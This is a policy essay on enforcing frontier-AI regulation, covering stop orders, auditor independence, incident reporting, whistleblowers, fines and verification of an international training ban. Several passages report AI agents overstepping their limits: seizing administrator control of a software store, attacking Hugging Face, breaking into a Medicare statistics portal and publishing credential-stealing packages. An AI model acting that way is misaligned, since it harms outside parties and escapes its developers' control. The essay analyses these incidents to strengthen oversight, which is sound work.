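For example, OpenAI's staff knew by early July 2026 that some of its agents had taken administrator-level control of a software store. The bill would have required OpenAI to report this within 72 hours if it amounted to "loss of control", which the bill does not define. But the Secretary could hardly have shown that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was impending, and the agents went on to cause far less harm than that. An order to stop the test for a week while someone checked the repairs would have cost little and probably would have prevented the attack, but the bill does not provide for such an order.

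The attack also took place during an evaluation of hacking ability. A law that exempted everything that happens during adversarial testing, in which developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, could exclude this incident entirely. The FRONTIER Act's exemption is much narrower. A company would not have to report that a model had deceived it in a test designed to bring out deception, but it would have to report loss of control wherever it happened.

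A better design would have at least two levels of stop order. An official could order a short, limited pause with only evidence that a safeguard had failed, but would need evidence of catastrophic risk to suspend a whole model for a long period. This would also make the power easier to use, since officials may hesitate to declare an impending catastrophe when all they have is a worrying report.

A regulator may hesitate to order a stop even when the legal threshold for doing so is low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type that it considers unsafe. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the type could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to handle the malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019,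 and the FAA grounded the type three days later, after most other countries had done so.

Bureau of AI criticises both California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act outline for using standards "of judgment, not measurements". The criticism is fair, but exact measurements may not be available. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly said that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that "do not yet exist". Congress could require the new office to publish a list of warning signs and update it often, so that companies would know roughly what would prompt a visit from an official.

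### Auditors chosen by the company

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company hires its own auditor. For the yearly audits, neither may have a financial stake in the other. The auditor's fee also cannot depend on the result, a rule that Anthropic's draft shares. These rules prevent the most obvious ways of buying a favorable audit, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

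Economists have measured this effect in Gujarat, in western India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues kept this system for some factories. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

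Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This threat is strong if failures are common enough to expose bad auditors, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax auditor could keep its clients happy for years before anything went wrong.

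The bill also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. People injured in a disaster, and the families of those killed, could sue only for "willful misconduct", and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost property could not sue at all. Supporters can reply that no auditor could afford insurance against a catastrophe, so nobody would take the job without this protection. Capping liability, for example at ten times the audit fee, might have kept some pressure on auditors without bankrupting them.

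The auditors would also choose their own methods. The Under Secretary would have to approve each auditor's plan, but two approved auditors could use different tests, and Tarn could hire whichever it expected to be easier. Every auditor would have to apply the bill's vague standard that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, nevertheless praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far (Capitol Releases).

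In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding rules (ARI, 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazard levels with required safeguards at each level, similar to the scales for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would also have independent examiners work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks.

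If Congress keeps private auditors, it should copy the Gujarat experiment. The new office could assign each company an auditor, pay the auditor from an industry levy and repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. That would cost the companies about the same as hiring auditors themselves.

Examiners inside a company would learn about problems sooner, but they also need bosses who will act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

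### Whether the government could hire enough experts

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary's office to write the rules for safety frameworks and auditors within 180 days, license the auditors, review every incident report from a developer and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. The bill authorises no money for all this work, apart from fees that pay for a register of developers. According to LawAI, the sponsors' earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing body, to run a similar system.

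Reviewing new models would not need a very large staff by government standards. Suppose a proper review takes five people six weeks, or 30 weeks of work. If the number of models above the American compute threshold grew from about 30 in 2027 to 200 in 2030, as some projections suggest, reviewers would face about 57 new models a year. That is 1,710 weeks of work, or a year's work for roughly 38 people. The US nuclear regulator has nearly 3,000 staff and oversees fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other uses of nuclear material.

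Finding the right 38 people would be harder. The general federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay their best researchers many times that. Congress could exempt the office from the scale. Even at $1 million each, 38 experts would cost $38 million a year, well under the $100 million in the earlier draft. But some would soon leave for the companies they had been inspecting, and others might be lenient with a future employer. Barring them from such jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, but would also make recruiting harder.

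Without its own experts, the government would have to trust what companies and their auditors told it. The FAA delegated much of its certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and its officials did not fully understand the software that contributed to the crashes. So the office needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of the auditors' tests, even if the auditors do most of the work.

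### Political misuse

The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, so a president who disliked an AI company, or whose friends owned a rival, could press the Secretary to halt the company's best model. A 45-day stop could do serious damage even if the company eventually won. Tarn expected a three-month delay to cost $400 million, so half that time might cost $200 million, and some customers would not come back.

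The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. The Secretary must explain each order, inform Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger has passed. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different. The hearing is the weakest point, because the Secretary can choose who conducts it. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. Sending disputes to an independent panel of technical experts and judges within a week would protect companies better, and would rarely leave a dangerous model running.

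The limits on the president also leave a gap, because they apply only when the government acts largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid the hearing and the deadlines could cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, and use export controls, as the government did against Anthropic in June. The bill might not have prevented that directive.

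A politically motivated Secretary could also do nothing. The bill allows the Secretary to issue an order but never requires one, even after a licensed auditor reports an imminent catastrophe. Congress would receive reports on every order, but not on the warnings the Secretary ignored. Inaction may be the more likely abuse, since President Trump has opposed new limits on AI companies and the largest developers can spend heavily on lobbying.

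Letting states act is one protection against a passive federal government. Critics such as ARI objected to the July bill's limits on state law, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also pointed out that the bill gave employees no channel for reporting violations. Under the July wording, California could perhaps have kept a power to shut down a model, because emergency orders are not among the subjects closed to the states. But it could not have required the independent tests that would show when to use that power.

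State powers also have a drawback. If California ordered a company to switch off a model that ran on servers there, users in the other 49 states, who did not elect California's governor, could lose it too. Congress could instead require the Secretary to answer every auditor's warning in writing within a few days and to send both to Congress. A Secretary could still refuse to act, but would have to put the reasons on record before anyone knew whether the auditor was right.

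## Detecting and punishing violations within one country

Tarn, the hypothetical developer, could hardly hide an illegal release, since any customer could try the model the same day, but it could hide an illegal training run much more easily. If only Tarn's own engineers used the finished model, outsiders would see nothing but a data centre drawing power. A leading developer has many more chips than it needs for one run of 10^26 operations, and nobody can tell from an electricity bill whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Officials therefore depend on what the company reports, what inspectors find and what employees are willing to tell them.

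Some of the incidents of 2026 came to light because someone outside the company noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. A letter to OpenAI from Representative Casar's office says the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This overstates the companies' control when a victim or an independent tester can speak, but there may be neither when a model crosses a legal limit inside the company.

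### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had already tried and failed to get private data from another government body. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based largely on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

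| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
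| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about how long OpenAI took. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it, the news would have come at least 26 days sooner. This rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of old agent runs. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. The government also lost nine days, so a reporting law needs to name an office that is always ready to receive reports.

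### What companies have to report

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so read literally, the definition did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts.

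It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that a company has never sold in the EU. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way, and LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more likely reason the duty applied. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

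OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

California's SB 53 has similar gaps. A report only has to include the date, the reason the incident counts, whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain" description of what happened. The law does not authorize the state's emergency office to demand an investigation. LawAI recommends that developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It is much easier for an engineer to see that an agent has escaped a test environment than to judge whether the escape "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic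 risk", as one of the current categories requires.

LawAI also wants officials to be able to compel records and testimony, and developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. California's experience with OpenAI suggests why. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has published technical reports and let METR investigate the main attack, but it chose what to disclose, and an inspector looking for a violation would want to decide what to see.

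### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a violation months before an inspector could find it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards can encourage employees to expose fraud, though the difference may have other causes.

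In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which later backed down. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and others were legal. A ban on reckless development would partly solve this problem, because anyone reporting recklessness would then be reporting a violation. But an engineer can't know in advance whether a jury will call a risk "unjustifiable", so the law would need to protect anyone who reasonably believed it was.

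SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A chip engineer who discovered a secret training run by chance would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a crime, but perhaps not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

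Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not publicly identify the information or the policies.

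The researchers give more detailed accounts. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way. They say Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. They say she asked OpenAI to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive email. All three deny leaking to the press.

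Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may fairly dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but one that wanted to silence critics could give the same reason. SB 53 probably does not cover disclosures to METR, a private nonprofit, because it protects only disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company. Legislators could extend the protection to disclosures made to approved outside evaluators. Twenty House Democrats have asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their request gives employees no right to sue.

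### The advantage of not knowing

Criminal recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a company can sometimes protect itself by staying ignorant. Suppose Tarn could run a safety test for $5 million, with a one in five chance of finding a flaw that would take three months and $400 million to fix. If the test found the flaw, Tarn would have to accept the delay or release the model knowing of the danger. Testing and fixing any flaw would cost Tarn $85 million on average ($5 million for the test, plus a fifth of $400 million). Not testing would cost nothing under a law that punished only conscious risk-taking. Tarn would still have commercial reasons to test, and victims could sue it for negligence, but the criminal law would discourage testing.

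Doubts are also harder to prove if nobody writes them down. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but these cover only the assessments a company chooses to make. LawAI notes that a company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing risks less thoroughly.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An email telling staff not to test a model for biological weapons capabilities because of what the test might show could meet this standard, but merely neglecting to run the test would not.

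Mandatory testing would close that gap by making failure to test an offence in itself. But a company could run the required tests badly, or run no others. LawAI similarly proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. That would have given OpenAI a legal reason to search its old agent runs sooner.

A stricter "should have known" standard would make Tarn liable whether or not it ran the test, so Tarn would gain nothing by staying ignorant. It would also punish honest mistakes, which most people would accept as grounds for a fine but not for a long prison sentence. American food law does allow a conviction without proof of knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem, though he was fined only $250.

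After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress made chief executives of listed companies personally certify their companies' financial reports. Under this rule, in force since 2002, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The first one charged was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said he had not known about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

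A signed statement that a model is safe "to the best of my knowledge" would have the same weakness. An AI certificate should instead list which tests the staff ran, the worst result, and who objected to the release. An executive who signed it could not later claim never to have seen that result. The fairest combination is probably to require testing and certification, fine companies for what they should have known, and imprison only people who knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

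### When a fine stops deterring

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Suppose a law forbids Tarn to release its model without better filters, and Tarn can earn $400 million by breaking it for 90 days. Several bills propose fines of about $1 million a day. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

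| Daily fine | Total over 90 days | Chance of paying needed to deter Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $90 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $2 million | $180 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $20 million | $1.8 billion | More than 22% |

The largest fine would apply only after officials had found the problem and issued an order. Secret violations would be fined at the lower rate, even though they need the highest fine because the authorities are least likely to catch them.

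These sums are also small beside the income of a leading developer. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $55 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take less than 2% of that, and $20 million a day a little over a third. Revenue has probably risen a good deal since, so the fines would now be an even smaller share. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue, or $600 million on revenue of $20 billion. That would deter a violation worth $400 million only if the chance of paying the fine was above two-thirds.

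Daily fines work well for long violations, such as operating for a year without a required audit, but poorly for brief disasters. California says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so the fine would be $2.5 million at the lower rate and $50 million at the higher one. A legislature could fix this by counting from the day the company first neglected a safeguard, or by basing the fine on what the company gained.

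Tarn could answer that no real company reasons so coldly, since executives worry about their reputations and may want to obey the law. That is true of many companies most of the time, but the penalty matters most for a company that has already decided to take the risk.

### Which sanctions change what companies do

Research on older industries suggests that modest penalties can work if companies expect the regulator to enforce them. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took the threat of fines more seriously. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

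David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that inspections also help. Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces they had not picked. In another study, Johnson found that when the federal safety agency issued a press release about one workplace's violations, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations in later inspections. The agency would have needed about 210 more inspections to get the same result.

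All three studies concern common violations that inspectors know how to recognise. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a regulator might get only one chance to punish one of them and deter the others. Still, the results favour spending money on inspectors and publishing what they find over relying on an enormous fine that nobody expects to pay.

The threat of prison can deter executives whose companies can afford any fine. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2010 that some price-fixing cartels had stayed out of the United States because their members feared American jails. His claim is useful evidence, although he was describing his own office's success. But convictions are hard to get, and sentences can be short. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, a jury convicted the company's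 former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break safety rules but acquitted him of more serious charges, and he got a year in prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act threatens 20 years, which may frighten engineers but also make jurors hesitate to convict.

A court can order a company to make specific repairs, and a company that disobeys is in contempt. But the judge has to know what to order and whether the company has done it. The Californian utility PG&E was under court supervision for safety crimes connected with a fatal gas explosion when its power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the supervision ended in 2022, the judge called the company "a continuing menace to California", but he could not close it because millions of people relied on it for electricity.

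That problem is most severe for forced dissolution. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 people in the United States, collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing the Enron investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since often preferred to settle with large companies, although the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found no listed American company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. An AI developer would know that a government whose hospitals and armed forces relied on its models would be even more reluctant to close it.

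If a developer were closed, its model weights, chips and staff might also go to a less careful rival. A court could instead order the company to delete the illegal model. The US Federal Trade Commission has already made companies, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Deletion would take away much of what the developer hoped to gain but leave its legal products running. Inspectors would have to make sure that no copy survived and that the company had not already used the model to train its successor.

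## Enforcing a ban across borders

An American court could order Tarn, the hypothetical developer, to delete an illegal model, but it has no power over a company in Beijing. Opponents of a national ban say it would push AGI development into other countries, into secret government projects, or onto the internet as models anyone can download. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

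### Whether China would take the lead

Chinese developers are months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that their models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a smaller gap as of 3 December, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The gap may grow again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, with export controls on chips among the causes.

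If American companies stopped, a rival seven months behind might need more than seven months to catch up, because it learns a lot from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from a forecasting group's judgement that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. In Gan's model, this requires the follower to get 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas at first, with less to copy as it closes the gap. Nobody has measured the real share. Gan also finds that a national cap on the leader's monthly risk can raise the world's chance of a catastrophe even though it lowers the leader's chance of causing one, because the rival can draw level when both countries' systems are highly capable.

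Other governments' strongest leverage over Chinese AI development is the supply of advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items on the international control list for nuclear exports (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). But China is building its own chip industry, and existing export controls have slowed its developers without stopping them. If the Chinese government wanted to stop them, it would have to deal with dozens of strong developers, by Gul's (2026) count in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

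Chinese officials talk about the dangers of AI but have not offered to halt its development. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that AI could be a Pandora's box. Some Chinese researchers go further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A month before the call, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said his company aimed to build superintelligence.

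Supporters of a worldwide halt accept much of the objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect a pause by both the US and China would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They doubt that large secret state projects exist yet, but think governments may start some.

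A permanent national ban on superintelligence therefore cannot work for long on its own. A national law against reckless conduct is easier to defend, because even if other countries did not adopt one, it would make accidents less likely at the American companies that have the most capable models. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, had nothing to do with China.

### Models that anyone can download

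Many of the best Chinese models have open weights. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes them as a cheaper alternative that may be eroding the American lead. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. If every developer stopped tomorrow, people could still use and modify models nearly as good as today's best closed ones.

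A government can forbid websites from hosting a model and cloud companies from running it. That would stop most casual users, because large models need expensive hardware. But a determined group could get the hardware, and would be hard to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which would fit on 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A ban on publishing model weights therefore has to be enforced before publication, and only the developer's own government can easily do that. This makes Chinese cooperation more valuable, because an American ban would do little if Chinese companies released similar models a few months later.

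### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would start with the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council and then recruit as many others as possible. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who broke its training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove it.

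The limits are strict:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of California's threshold, and less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations.

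Smaller runs would need no permission, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility within 120 days. The owners could keep the chips and use them to run existing models. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making them. The 120-day deadline is doubtful, because the search for the smallest clusters is expected to take two years, according to the draft's appendix.

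The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that could evade monitoring. Drug discovery and other specialised uses of AI would stay legal. Because the ban covers teaching and publishing, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge in the United States. The US government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule.

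If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. However, the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. But Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever requested such an inspection.

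A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

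### What inspectors could find

Registered data centres would be the easiest sites to inspect. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting data centres to slow cables could prevent large training runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how its computing power was used.

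Other tools are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that treaty proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist in a reliable enough form, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until then, inspectors could require operators to switch off any chips whose use they cannot check.

Undeclared chips are much harder to deal with. This table draws mainly on *How to Catch a GPU* and the appendix to MIRI's draft.

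| Method | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment at sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller sites, whose cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Whether the user is a data centre, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine |
| Sales records | The companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips | Smuggled chips, and the location of the others |
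| Inspections at short notice | Chips at a suspected site | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Concealment makes the search harder. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, and concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

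The next table shows how quickly a hidden site could train a model, using the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the draft's limit (10^24) | Time to reach California's threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |

A site with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit before inspectors arrived, so the treaty depends on finding such sites before anyone uses them. If only runs far above the limit are dangerous, investigators would have months to find such a site before it completed one. MIRI set its limit low partly to leave this margin, but better algorithms would eliminate it.

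### If algorithms keep improving

Critics of chip controls object that better algorithms will undermine them. Scher and colleagues agree, which is why they would also ban research. They assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years, and satellites would no longer be much help with enforcement. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, that drop would take one year.

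A research ban would be hard to verify. Scher lists 28 methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and AI tools that check code for banned work. None could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and one such cluster would have been enough to develop about half the innovations in Barnett's study. But innovations that help only at large scale need bigger experiments, which are easier to detect. Scher also expects most people to obey the law, and guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep in touch with many of them.

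AI systems may soon matter more to enforcement than human researchers do. MIRI's draft says that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That is out of date, since METR now thinks AI is speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. Inspectors would now also have to check whether chips running existing models were doing banned research. A government could also copy an AI that does research to a hidden site far more easily than it could recruit a human researcher.

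Growing stocks of chips would weaken an agreement too. In Gan's model, both countries pause while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the frontier if it secretly restarted work. After two years it would need less than six months, so its rival would have less time to respond. Each side therefore needs more and more monitoring to feel safe. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months.

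These numbers depend on assumed costs and benefits, but any long pause would face the underlying problem. MIRI's draft addresses part of it by banning research into better chips and letting the council cap annual chip production. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but because the research ban would be so hard to enforce, it seems safer to assume the halt would last a few years.

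### Two treaties with opposite lessons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and under the convention no other country could insist on visiting the plant. Defectors revealed much of the truth, and President Yeltsin admitted the cause of the outbreak in 1992. Negotiators later drew up an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its companies' trade secrets. AI developers would probably raise the same objection to inspections under an AGI ban.

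Nuclear inspections have worked better. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections are only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on American protection.

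The nuclear system has also failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared ones. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, but other governments still did not manage to stop it from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty would therefore need a credible response to cheating as well as a way to detect it.

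### An atomic agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that the country's rules were good enough and that it enforced them. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

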